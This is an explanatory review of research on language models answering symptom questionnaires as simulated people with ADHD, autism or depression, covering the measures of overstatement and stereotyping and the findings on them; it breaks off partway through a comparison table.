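# Overstated symptoms in language-model simulations of people with ADHD and autism

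## Simulated respondents and symptom questionnaires

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. If someone tells it to answer as a 30-year-old woman with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), it will fill in a symptom questionnaire or describe her working day. The description of her is a persona, and a model answering as a persona is a simulated respondent. Researchers, teachers and clinicians now use simulated respondents in place of people with ADHD, autism, depression and other psychiatric conditions.

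Simulated respondents can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may overstate symptoms, reporting more than the people they simulate do, or they may stereotype, showing a group's supposedly typical traits more uniformly than its real members do. Few studies have checked for either problem in ADHD or autism, and a good part of the evidence comes from the much larger literature on depression.

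### Who uses them

Validating a new questionnaire takes many respondents. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, cite rules of thumb of ten participants per draft question, or about 300 in all, and note that even a simple scale often takes more than a year to validate. They had a language model answer as British residents of a given age, gender and ethnicity. In three of four studies the simulated answers grouped the questions as intended, but the spread of scores differed markedly from that of real people. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) uses simulated respondents to check whether each question measures what it should. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, propose "synthetic participants"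 for tests of ADHD and autism, so that designers can find faults in a draft before testing it on real people.

How much distortion in simulated respondents matters depends on what they are used for. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, point out that a pilot study needs only the direction of an effect, whereas replacing a human sample outright needs every property of the data to be right at once. They compared 37 models with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees and concluded that the models were not a drop-in replacement. Similarly, simulated respondents who overstate symptoms can still help a designer find ambiguous wording in a symptom scale, but they are unsuitable for choosing a cutoff score.

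Simulations can also be used to train teachers. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a trainee who rehearses adapting a lesson for a simulated student with attention difficulties before meeting a real class. About 11% of school-age children in the United States have ADHD, so most teachers will meet such students, but recruiting them for practice or research is expensive and ethically awkward.

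Counsellors already train with simulated patients, and one experiment shows that the patients' behaviour affects how they counsel. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with simulated patients, with or without automated feedback. The feedback group got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, while the practice-only group became less empathetic by about half a standard deviation. Louie and colleagues suggest that the novices gave less advice because the simulated patients pushed back when it was unwanted, and showed less empathy because the patients responded no differently to it.

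Developers also use simulated patients to test software, including AI therapists and programs that interview people and rate their symptoms. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), for instance, is a set of simulated counselling sessions for testing whether software can track depression from one session to the next. *The Average Patient* (2026) points out that some test patients must lack some symptoms, because an assessment program has to recognise which symptoms someone has as well as how severe they are.

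Some designers avoid simulated respondents. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) presents a tool for judging how demanding a website or app might be for people with ADHD or dyslexia. A language model describes the task and the screen, and fixed rules handle the rest of the assessment. The tool does not generate answers in the voice of a neurodivergent person, partly because Beckefeld and Detjen worry about stereotyping.

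### The conditions

ADHD is a lasting pattern of inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity that interferes with daily life. In adults, the hyperactivity is often a restlessness that other people can't see. The more visible signs are chronic procrastination, trouble getting organised and spells of very intense focus.

Autism involves persistent difficulties in social communication, restricted or repetitive behaviour, and often unusual responses to sound, light or touch. The questionnaire research on simulated autistic adults covers people with intact general cognitive abilities. Clinicians call this group Level 1, and the older term is high-functioning.

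Cognitive disengagement syndrome, formerly called "sluggish cognitive tempo", is a cluster of symptoms similar to ADHD. People with the syndrome daydream persistently, have mental fog, feel drowsy during the day and move slowly, so they seem absent-minded rather than hyperactive.

These conditions overlap, and it is easy to mistake one for another on a questionnaire. Chiappone and colleagues cite an estimate that ADHD and autism occur together in around 28% of cases. Even the same difficulty may have different causes. An autistic person may find the give-and-take of conversation hard to read, while a person with ADHD reads it well enough but loses track or interrupts. Many autistic adults, especially women, also hide or compensate for their traits (known as masking), sometimes so well that nobody recognises the condition for decades.

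Beckefeld and Detjen warn designers against treating a diagnosis as a specification of behaviour, since people who share one differ in their characteristics, strategies and needs. *The Average Patient* notes similar variation in depression. Of two patients whom a clinician would call equally ill, one may sleep badly and have lost interest in things while the other feels worthless and cannot concentrate. A simulation can therefore match the overall severity of patients' symptoms and still misrepresent which symptoms each person has.

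### The questionnaires

Most of the numbers on ADHD, autism and depression come from seven questionnaires. The totals below are calculated from the number of items and the points available for each item.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Items and points per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale) | Inattention; hyperactivity and impulsivity | 18 items, 0–4 | 0–72 |
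| BAARS-IV (Barkley Adult ADHD Rating Scale–IV) | ADHD symptoms (18 items) and cognitive disengagement (9 items) | 27 items, 1–4 | 27–108 |
| CAARS (Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales), ADHD Index | ADHD symptoms | 12 items, 0–3 | 0–36 |
| AQ (Autism-Spectrum Quotient) | Social skill, communication, imagination, attention to detail, attention switching | 50 items, 0 or 1 | 0–50 |
| RAADS-R (Ritvo Autism Asperger Diagnostic Scale–Revised) | Social relatedness, language, circumscribed interests, sensory and motor traits | 80 items, 0–3 | 0–240 |
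| PHQ-8 (Patient Health Questionnaire, eight items) | Depressive symptoms over the past two weeks | 8 items, 0–3 | 0–24 |
| PHQ-9 (the same with a ninth item) | As above, plus thoughts of death or self-harm | 9 items, 0–3 | 0–27 |

The BAARS-IV starts at one point per item, so a person with no symptoms scores 27. The AQ offers four degrees of agreement, but the original scoring, which Chiappone and colleagues used, gives one point for any answer that points towards autism, whether mild or strong. The RAADS-R options describe when a trait was present instead of how often: never, only before the age of 16, both then and now, or only now. A model answering for someone therefore needs information about that person's childhood, or it has to guess.

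The CAARS has two parallel forms, a self-report and an observer rating of the same person's behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used both and kept the 12-item ADHD Index from each. The model answered the 26-item self-report as the persona, then three other language-model instances read what the persona had said and filled in the 30-item observer form. The two scores can differ because a persona may claim a symptom on the self-report without displaying it in conversation.

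The two depression questionnaires share eight items: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite changes, feeling bad about oneself, trouble concentrating, and slowed or restless movement. Respondents rate each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Trouble concentrating and restlessness are also features of ADHD, so a person with ADHD can score points on these items without being depressed. Researchers who simulate patients sometimes prefer the shorter form, which omits the item on self-harm. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, left that item out because it could trigger the models' safety refusals.

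Clinicians read PHQ-9 totals in severity bands, which *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) lists as minimal (0–4), mild (5–9), moderate (10–14), moderately severe (15–19) and severe (20–27). On both the PHQ-8 and the PHQ-9, a total of 10 is the usual cutoff for further assessment. American adults averaged about 3 points on the PHQ-8 in the national survey data that Keough analysed for 2005 to 2018. The help-seeking users of an AI mental health service in the fine-tuning study averaged about 16 on the PHQ-9.

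None of these totals is a diagnosis. To diagnose ADHD in an adult, a clinician must establish that the person has at least five symptoms in a domain, that they began before age 12, and that they impair more than one part of the person's life, usually with help from a relative or someone else who knows the person well. An autism diagnosis requires a developmental history and direct observation. A questionnaire records only what people report about themselves, and Chiappone and colleagues told participants that the results had no diagnostic validity. They grouped participants by score instead of diagnosis because many adults with marked traits have never been assessed.

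Symptoms are "overstated" here when a simulation scores higher than the person's own questionnaire answers. Someone who habitually masks their symptoms may answer too low, so the simulated score might be closer to what a clinician would find. Comparing the questionnaires cannot show which score is more accurate. It can show that the simulation differs from the self-report it was supposed to reproduce, which is what matters to anyone using simulated respondents in place of real ones.

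### What goes into a persona

Personas differ mainly in how much information they give the model. The sparsest is a label persona, which gives only a diagnosis, a severity word or some demographic facts. Keough combined race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status into 120 groups and had models complete the PHQ-8 for each, with no mention of depression in the persona description. The personas in *The Average Patient* are mostly a single line naming a severity, such as moderate depression. In both studies, the model has to supply every symptom.

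In the high-intensity prompt used by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the student frequently loses focus partway through projects, misplaces things, misses deadlines, feels restless inside and interrupts others. The moderate version lists the same symptoms but changes "frequently" to "sometimes" or "occasionally", and in the low version the student largely lacks them. Another format gives the three levels as 6, 3 and 1 out of 7. The default persona, used for comparison, consists of the words "You are a student." Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues stress that "high" and "moderate" describe the wording of the prompt, not clinical severity. The written descriptions also include many of the symptoms covered by ADHD questionnaires, so a high score partly reflects the model repeating its instructions.

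In an interview-grounded simulation, the model first reads a real person's answers to an interview and then responds as that person. Participants in the study by Chiappone and colleagues wrote answers to 29 open questions, which took most of them 30 to 40 minutes. The model received each person's answers, age and sex, worked out a psychological profile, and then completed the questionnaires as that person. The interviewers deliberately avoided questions that mirrored the test items, since these would have given the model the answers.

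A prompt that uses a diagnostic label or a symptom description specifies a kind of person, so a researcher can compare the simulated answers only with those of a group or with the wording of the prompt. If the prompt uses an interview with a real person, that person can fill in the same questionnaire, and the researcher can compare the two sets of answers item by item.

### Why a label might mislead

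The best-known argument against label personas is in *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). It has three parts, each with a different cause.

Misportrayal is a model's tendency to describe a group as outsiders see it. Most online text includes no description of its author. A woman with ADHD writing about climate policy seldom mentions her ADHD, so nothing links her words to the label. When the label does appear, the author may well be a parent, a doctor or a stranger writing about people with ADHD. A model prompted with "a person with ADHD" therefore draws at least as much on what others write about the group as on what its members write. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which would be an odd thing for someone to bring up when discussing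 their politics.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening, the loss of differences within a group, to the training objective. Models learn by raising the probability they assign to their training text, which, they argue, favours the most likely answer over the range of answers people give. But a model that met this objective perfectly would give rare answers at their true rate, so the objective alone does not make answers uniform. The flattening itself is well documented. All four models in the study gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories across a hundred responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this extra narrowness to the later tuning that makes chatbots well behaved.

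The third part, essentialising, is treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains what a person says. The prompt causes this more than the model does, because naming an identity already presents it as what matters. When the aim was only a wide range of answers, personas built from everyday details did at least as well as demographic labels, so researchers have little reason to use the labels for that purpose.

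Wang and colleagues tested for misportrayal with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and their answers for non-binary people in 16 of 24. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

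One of the 16 identities was "a person with ADD or ADHD", but it is not among those for which the paper reports the clearest misportrayal. The experiment did not include autism, which the paper discusses only for its history. Relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Participants with ADHD answered questions about life in America, immigration and climate change, and no one in the study filled in a symptom scale.

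The models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist in newer models as long as developers train on unattributed text in the same way. A later study from Penn State offers some support for this. It asked more than 1,500 personas on newer models, including GPT-4o, to describe themselves, and they used stereotyped language about minority groups more than comparable real people did. The remedies Wang and colleagues tried only partly helped. Using names typical of a group brought answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups said, but no name signals ADHD. Increasing the randomness of the output made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

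The argument predicts some errors on symptom questionnaires better than others. Flattening should make simulated people with ADHD too alike. Misportrayal should make them show more of the symptoms that other people notice, such as fidgeting and interrupting, and less of the private restlessness that many adults describe. Neither implies that total scores will be too high, since the members of a flattened group could all resemble a mild case as easily as a severe one.

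## How overstatement is measured

Suppose a person with ADHD rates six symptoms from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), and two simulations of that person rate the same symptoms. The answers in this table are invented, and the last column gives the average result of picking every answer at random.

| | Real person | Simulation A | Simulation B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4, 0, 3, 0, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 3 | 0 to 4, equally likely |
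| Total | 12 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Signed error | – | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| MAE | – | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Normalised MAE | – | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Exact matches | – | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1.2 of 6 |
| Symptoms reported | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

Simulation A's total is exactly right, but only because it includes two symptoms the person doesn't have and understates the three worst ones. Simulation B puts the high and low answers in the right places but adds a point to five of the six items, so its total is five points too high. A would be better for choosing a screening cutoff, and B for studying which symptoms occur together.

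### Signed error and absolute error

Signed error is the most direct measure of overstatement:

signed error = simulated total − real total

A positive average signed error means that the simulation scores too high, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Simulation A's six errors are −2, +2, −1, +2, −1 and 0, which add up to zero. Errors can also cancel across a group of people. A model that pulls everyone towards the middle of the scale will overstate mild cases and understate severe ones, and its average signed error may be close to zero. The average is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the error separately for people with low and high real scores.

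With label personas, researchers instead subtract a population average, so the result depends on which population they choose. Keough's low-income personas mentioned being on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. They scored 5.5 points above low-income adults in general on the PHQ-8, but only 4.2 points above those on Medicaid, so almost a quarter of the apparent overstatement came from the choice of comparison group. The choice between mean and median also matters, because most adults have few depressive symptoms and a small number have many. The overall overstatement in Keough's data is 4 points when measured from the mean and 5 points when measured from the median adult, who scores 2.

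Mean absolute error (MAE) ignores direction. For a questionnaire with n items, where s is a simulated answer and r the real one:

MAE = (|s₁ − r₁| + |s₂ − r₂| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|) / n

Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the mean absolute error (MAE), so A's invented and missing symptoms both raise its MAE. B has the smaller MAE, 0.83 against 1.33, even though it's the one that overstates. A study that reports only MAE could therefore rank an overstating model first without showing that it overstates.

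Reporting both measures solves much of this. The average signed error per item cannot exceed the MAE in size, and equals it only when every error goes the same way. B's signed error per item is +0.83, equal to its MAE, so all of its error is overstatement. A's signed error is 0 and its MAE is 1.33, so its overstatements and understatements cancel out.

An error of one point means more on a four-point scale than on a ten-point one. Chiappone and colleagues therefore also divided the MAE by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers:

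normalised MAE = MAE / (highest answer − lowest answer)

This puts questionnaires on a common scale from 0 to 1, but their errors still mean different things. A one-point error on the ASRS is one step in how often a symptom occurs, while on the RAADS-R it might be a wrong guess about someone's childhood.

The exact-match rate is the number of identical answers divided by the number of items. It's easy to understand, but an answer that is one point off lowers it as much as an answer that is four points off. A and B tie at one match in six. On a questionnaire with items scored 0 or 1, like the AQ, the exact-match rate adds no information to the MAE, because the two always sum to one.

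### Better than what?

An MAE of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a bad simulation would score. Chiappone and colleagues compared their models with random answers, which are easy to beat. If the true answer is 0 or 4, a random guess is off by 2 points on average, and so is a constant answer of 2. If the true answer is 1 or 3, the random guess is off by 1.4 points on average and the constant answer by 1. If it is 2, the random guess is off by 1.2 points on average and the constant answer is correct. Always picking the middle option is therefore never worse on average than guessing at random and is usually better, though it uses no information about the person, and this is exactly how Simulation A beats the random column.

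A more demanding baseline uses the answers people generally give. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four Claude and Llama models the demographic details of real respondents to two large attitude surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and had the models answer as those people. The main baseline was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among other respondents with similar details. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table, at 59% correct. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. They did no better when Chen and colleagues scored them by mean absolute error (MAE), which gives credit for near misses.

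These were label personas answering questions about attitudes, and Chen and colleagues say that richer personas might do better. The same baseline would work for symptom questionnaires. A researcher could predict each participant's answer to an item from the average answer of all the other participants. A model that has read half an hour of someone's writing about their own life should predict the answer more accurately than that. If it doesn't, the scores show no benefit from the interview.

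### The share above a cutoff

Clinics and public health planners often care less about the average than about how many people need a closer look:

share above cutoff = people scoring at or above the cutoff / all people

In Keough's study, 18.2% of simulated adults scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The comparison covers only cisgender personas because the national survey doesn't identify transgender adults. Someone using the simulation to plan a service would expect about two and a half times the real caseload.

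The share of people above the cutoff doesn't measure how far each person is from it. If most of a group scores 9, a one-point rise changes the share enormously, while the same rise in a group averaging 3 barely affects it. The share also doesn't show how scores are distributed. About one real adult in 170 scores 20 or more on the PHQ-8, the severe band, but none of Keough's 14,400 simulated adults did. More than half of the simulated adults scored between 5 and 9, compared with only 15% of real adults. The simulation therefore overstated both the average and the number of people above the cutoff, but it contained no severe cases that could be used to test a crisis-detection program.

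### Comparing people with equal totals

Breadth, the number of symptoms someone reports at all, depends partly on the total score, which limits its use for detecting invented symptoms. On the six-item scale, someone who scores 3 can report at most three symptoms, and someone who scores 24 must report all six with the highest rating. If simulated people score higher than real ones, they will tend to report more symptoms for that reason alone.

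*The Average Patient* deals with this by comparing simulated respondents only with real people who have the same total, or nearly the same on long questionnaires. The comparison then holds the height of the score fixed, and any difference that remains lies in which symptoms make it up. For a given total t:

breadth at t = average number of items scored above zero, among people whose total is t

Real people with a total of 12 can have from three to six of the six symptoms. The person in the example has four, and Simulation A has six. One person is not enough to establish a pattern, but if real people with a total of 12 averaged four symptoms and simulated ones always had six, the simulation would be spreading the same severity across too many symptoms. *The Average Patient* found this pattern in depression and several other conditions.

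Matching on the total removes overstatement from the comparison by design. Simulation B has to be compared with real people who score 17, and nobody can reach 17 on this scale with fewer than five symptoms. B's six symptoms look ordinary among these people, although the person it was meant to simulate has four. Breadth at equal totals can therefore supplement signed error but not replace it.

Researchers can match a simulated respondent only if a real person has the same total score. In one comparison in *The Average Patient*, which used a post-traumatic stress questionnaire and a sample of 469 Greek women who had given birth by caesarean, fewer than half of the simulated totals had a real match. When a model overstates symptoms badly, the answers excluded for lack of a match may well be the most exaggerated ones.

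Breadth is an average, so it can't show whether simulated people differ from one another. For that, *The Average Patient* takes two respondents with the same total, adds up the differences between their answers item by item, and averages over pairs:

diversity at t = average of |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|, where x and y are two people whose total is t

Suppose a second real person answers 0, 4, 0, 4, 2, 2. The total is again 12, but compared item by item, the answers differ from the first person's by 16 points. Two runs of Simulation A differ by 0, so a trainee who met it twice would not see how much two real patients with the same total can differ.

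One reasonable objection to measuring diversity this way is that a model given the same one-line persona fifty times is arguably describing one patient fifty times, and one patient should give similar answers. For this reason, Keough does not compare the spread of simulated scores with the spread in the population. The objection is weaker when the personas differ, and *The Average Patient* also tested 400 different client descriptions, using each once.

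High diversity doesn't prove realism either, because random noise also produces it. Diversity doesn't measure whether symptoms that tend to occur together in real people also do so in the simulation. When *The Average Patient* added enough noise to make simulated patients as varied as real ones, the correlations between symptoms lost nearly all resemblance to those in real patients. Studies that report a gain in diversity should therefore check the correlations as well.

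### When a test finds no difference

After measuring the gap between real and simulated scores, researchers usually test whether it is statistically significant. If it isn't, they are tempted to conclude that the simulation matches the real scores. Chiappone and colleagues drew that conclusion after an analysis of variance, which compares group averages, showed no significant difference between 26 adults and their simulations on three of four questionnaires.

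A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. A test can be non-significant because the difference is tiny or because the sample is too small to detect a large one. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles published between 2009 and 2021. They estimate that 76 to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding wrongly treat it as showing no effect.

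An equivalence test turns the question around. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say Δ points in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out anything that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the standard version, known as two one-sided tests. With D for the average difference (simulated minus real) and SE for its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

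t (lower) = (D + Δ) / SE

t (upper) = (D − Δ) / SE

If the first value is significantly above zero and the second significantly below it, the true difference probably lies between −Δ and +Δ. An easier way to get the same answer is to check the 90% confidence interval for the difference. The scores are equivalent at the usual 5% level when the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

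In another invented example, 26 adults have simulated ASRS totals that average 3 points above their real ones, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 11. If the researcher treats the real and simulated scores as two unrelated groups, the standard error is about 3 points, and the ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +8, so the data are compatible with the model overstating symptoms by 8 points on average. If a difference of 6 points would matter, the result is inconclusive.

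The two sets of scores aren't unrelated, though, since each simulation is based on a particular person. A paired comparison subtracts each person's real total from their simulated one and analyses the 26 differences. The standard deviation of those differences depends on the correlation r between real and simulated scores:

SD of differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

If r is 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences falls to about 7 points and the standard error to about 1.4. The 90% interval is then roughly 0.7 to 5.3, which excludes both zero and a difference of 6 points. The same 26 people and the same average difference are now enough to conclude that the simulation overstates symptoms, but by less than the amount considered important. Pairing narrows the interval more when the simulation tracks individuals more closely.

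Lakens calculates the sample sizes needed for equivalence tests. If the true difference is zero, a study needs 28 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, and 70 in each group to rule out 0.5. A study of 26 people that ignores the pairing is slightly too small to rule out even a large error reliably. A paired design needs half as many pairs as an unpaired design needs people per group, but its bound is in standard deviations of the differences within pairs.

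The choice of Δ matters a great deal, but no statistical rule determines it. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to base it on the consequences of acting on the result and to state their reasons. A test designer setting an ADHD cutoff should use a much narrower bound than one looking for confusing questions.

Keough shows how the choice of bound affects the conclusion. In the American population, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults on the PHQ-8. To see whether the models reproduced this gap, Keough compared 96 pairs of results with the same model, prompt and demographic details except race. The simulated gap was −0.13, with a 90% interval from −0.25 to −0.01. This is equivalent to zero if Δ is 0.33, the size of the real gap, but not if Δ is half that. The real disparity had therefore disappeared from the simulation, but the models may not have treated the two groups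 identically.

Passing an equivalence test can also be weak evidence of accuracy. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined GPT-4's predictions of the results of American survey experiments. In 58 of 156 comparisons, the predicted effect was equivalent to the human one within 0.2 standard deviations. But in 42 of those 58, a prediction of no effect would also have passed, because the human effect was close to zero. The remaining 16, where a prediction of no effect would have failed, are still far more than the one or two that Shao and colleagues would expect from a model that didn't respond to the treatments.

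Average symptom scores can also mislead. A simulation that gave all 26 adults the group's average total would match the group average perfectly but contain no information about any individual. A test on averages also needs a measure of individual error and a baseline that the simulation has to beat.

Shao and colleagues point out that generating more simulated answers can't make up for a shortage of real ones. When the two sets of scores are independent, a simulation can't pass a test whose bound is smaller than 1.645 times the standard error of the human average. For 26 adults, that minimum is about a third of a standard deviation, even with a million simulated respondents.

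### Measuring stereotypes

None of these measures shows whether a simulated person resembles a stereotype. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was an early attempt to measure that. It defines a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart from other people (individuation) and exaggerates the characteristics that do so.

To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a persona and 100 as "a person". They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference, so the comments cannot be caricatures.

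Exaggeration takes more steps. The model also writes as the persona with no topic given. A program finds the words that distinguish these texts from the generic person's comments on the topic, and converts both groups of words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The difference between the two averages gives a line with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. Each text then gets a score c for how far it leans towards the persona end:

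exaggeration = (c − c for a generic person on the topic) / (c for the persona with no topic − c for a generic person on the topic)

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic much as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it talks about its identity as much as if nobody had mentioned a topic. In simulated forum posts, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. None of the 15 personas had ADHD, autism or a psychiatric condition. Among later studies that build on the idea, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places caricatured personas in a simulated social network and traces the resulting polarisation mainly to the instructions inside the personas.

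The method compares a model's output only with other output from the same model, so it can't show how often real members of a group bring up their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 simulated a woman and was given no topic, it wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner, yet caricature scores for women were low. The method also fits symptom questionnaires poorly. Someone with ADHD who is asked about cars can either talk about cars or bring up their ADHD. But when the topic is attention and restlessness, talking about the topic is nearly the same as talking about ADHD, so the score loses its meaning.

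Chen and colleagues offer a measure that works on questionnaire answers and does use real people. It relies on eta-squared (η²), the share of all variation in a set of answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² in real people

η² ranges from 0, where a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where the group fully predicts it. A positive index means group membership predicts the simulated answers better than it predicts real ones.

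An invented example shows how stereotyping differs from overstatement. Two people with ADHD score 40 and 24 on the ASRS, and two people without it score 26 and 10. The group averages are 32 and 18, and η² is 0.43. A simulation gives the first pair 34 and 30 and the second pair 20 and 16. The averages haven't changed, so nothing is overstated, but η² has risen to 0.92. One person without ADHD originally scored higher than one person with it, but the simulated groups no longer overlap.

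Chen and colleagues found large effects of this kind for some attitudes. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in American respondents' answers about whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. These are among the most extreme cases. Across all the American questions and groupings, the median index for each model and prompt was between 0.03 and 0.10. More capable models were no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

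Part of the overstatement could come from the task. One of the two prompts asked for a single prediction of how a specific person would answer, and the sensible prediction is the most likely answer for someone with that profile. Even a forecaster who knew the true odds would give similar people the same answer, which removes the variation within groups and pushes η² up. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the index was also positive when the models gave a probability for every possible answer.

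Eta-squared ignores which group is higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6's single predictions had the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons. A researcher who applied the index to ADHD, which Chen and colleagues did not study, would also have to check the group averages.

A simulation can stereotype groups by exaggerating their differences, or it can make them too similar. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both errors with a single ratio. They take the distance between each country's survey answers and the average of all countries in the simulation, and divide it by the same distance in real data. A ratio above 100% means the simulation exaggerates the differences between countries, and a ratio below 100% means it understates them.

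When the persona gave only a country, the four models in the study exaggerated the differences, with ratios from 184 to 501%. When it gave a long list of personal attributes, the ratio fell to between 14 and 59%, so adding invented detail to a persona can replace exaggeration with flattening. The detailed personas still came closest to the real answers by most of the usual measures of fit, and researchers who relied on fit alone would have recommended them and missed the flattening. Chae and colleagues suggest that the flattening arose partly because they drew the attributes from a fixed list without regard to what is common in each country.

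## Questionnaire answers from personas given only a label

The largest comparisons of simulated and real symptom scores concern depression, anxiety, trauma and eating disorders, not ADHD or autism. The personas in these studies usually consist of only a label. Most of the studies find that simulated people score too high, but the size of the error depends heavily on which real people the researchers compare them with.

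### Personas with no diagnosis

Keough tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, four models cheap enough for bulk simulation. Each of the 120 demographic descriptions came in two versions, one laid out like a clinic's intake record and one written in the first person ("I am single"). Every model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses.

In the prompt, the models were told to base their answers on how likely symptoms are in that group of the American population, using federal health statistics as the reference. The prompt included each questionnaire's name, number of items and answer scale, but not the questions. The results therefore depended on the models remembering the PHQ-8 correctly. When Keough later asked them to list its items, every model gave all eight in the standard order on all 40 attempts.

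All four models overstated depressive symptoms in every group that has a national benchmark. The excess ranged from 2.8 points for high-income adults to 5.5 for low-income adults, and was about 4 points for both men and women. Writing the description as a clinician's intake record instead of in the first person raised scores by only 0.3 points.

The models also exaggerated the effect of income. Real low-income adults score 2 points higher than high-income adults, while the simulated gap was 4.75 points. Some of the excess comes from the mention of Medicaid in the low-income personas, but the simulated gap is still about 1.5 points too wide when the comparison uses real adults on Medicaid.

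The four models overstated symptoms in different ways. This table shows the percentage of cisgender adults in each PHQ-8 score range and each model's average overstatement across the groups.

| | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10 or more | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults | 77.1 | 15.4 | 7.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 | 86.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 73.4 | 21.8 | 4.9 points |
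| Gemini-3-Flash | 50.7 | 25.7 | 23.6 | 3.3 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 47.1 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 2.7 points |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the real share of people above the cutoff, but only because it gave nearly everyone a mild score, and its average score was among the least accurate. Gemini-3-Flash had a smaller average error but put three times too many people above the cutoff.

The models overstate mostly by reporting mild symptoms where real adults report none. Real adults answer "not at all" to about 75% of PHQ-8 items and "nearly every day" to 4%, compared with 34% and 1% for the models. The models also avoided the ends of the scale on anxiety and alcohol questionnaires. This helps explain why their averages were too high even though none of the cisgender personas scored in the severe band.

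Only 16 of the 28,800 responses reached that band, and all 16 came from transgender personas. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1 points, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women, and transgender men averaged 9.9, compared with 6.6 for cisgender men. There is no usable national benchmark for transgender adults, but the models' results differ too much to all be accurate. Being transgender added 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 points in Gemini-3-Flash.

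### Which real people to compare with

Keough's benchmark uses 2005–2018 data from a national household survey, and depression has become more common since then. In the survey's 2021–2023 round, the average adult score rose from 2.98 to 3.97. Against the newer data, each group's overstatement shrinks by about 0.9 to 1.3 points, but none disappears. The smallest, for high-income adults, falls from 2.75 to 1.83 points.

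The newer round also had participants enter their answers privately on a computer instead of giving them to an interviewer, and people admit to more stigmatised symptoms in private. A language model answers without an interviewer present, so the private format is arguably the fairer comparison. Some of the original gap probably reflects real people's reluctance to disclose symptoms to an interviewer.

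There is a second reason to doubt the 4-point figure. The prompt called the persona a "Standardized Patient" and the questionnaires a clinical battery, so the models may have simulated people at a clinic, who score higher than the general public. Keough compared the simulated average of 7.0 with several published samples:

| Real sample | Average PHQ-8 score | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|
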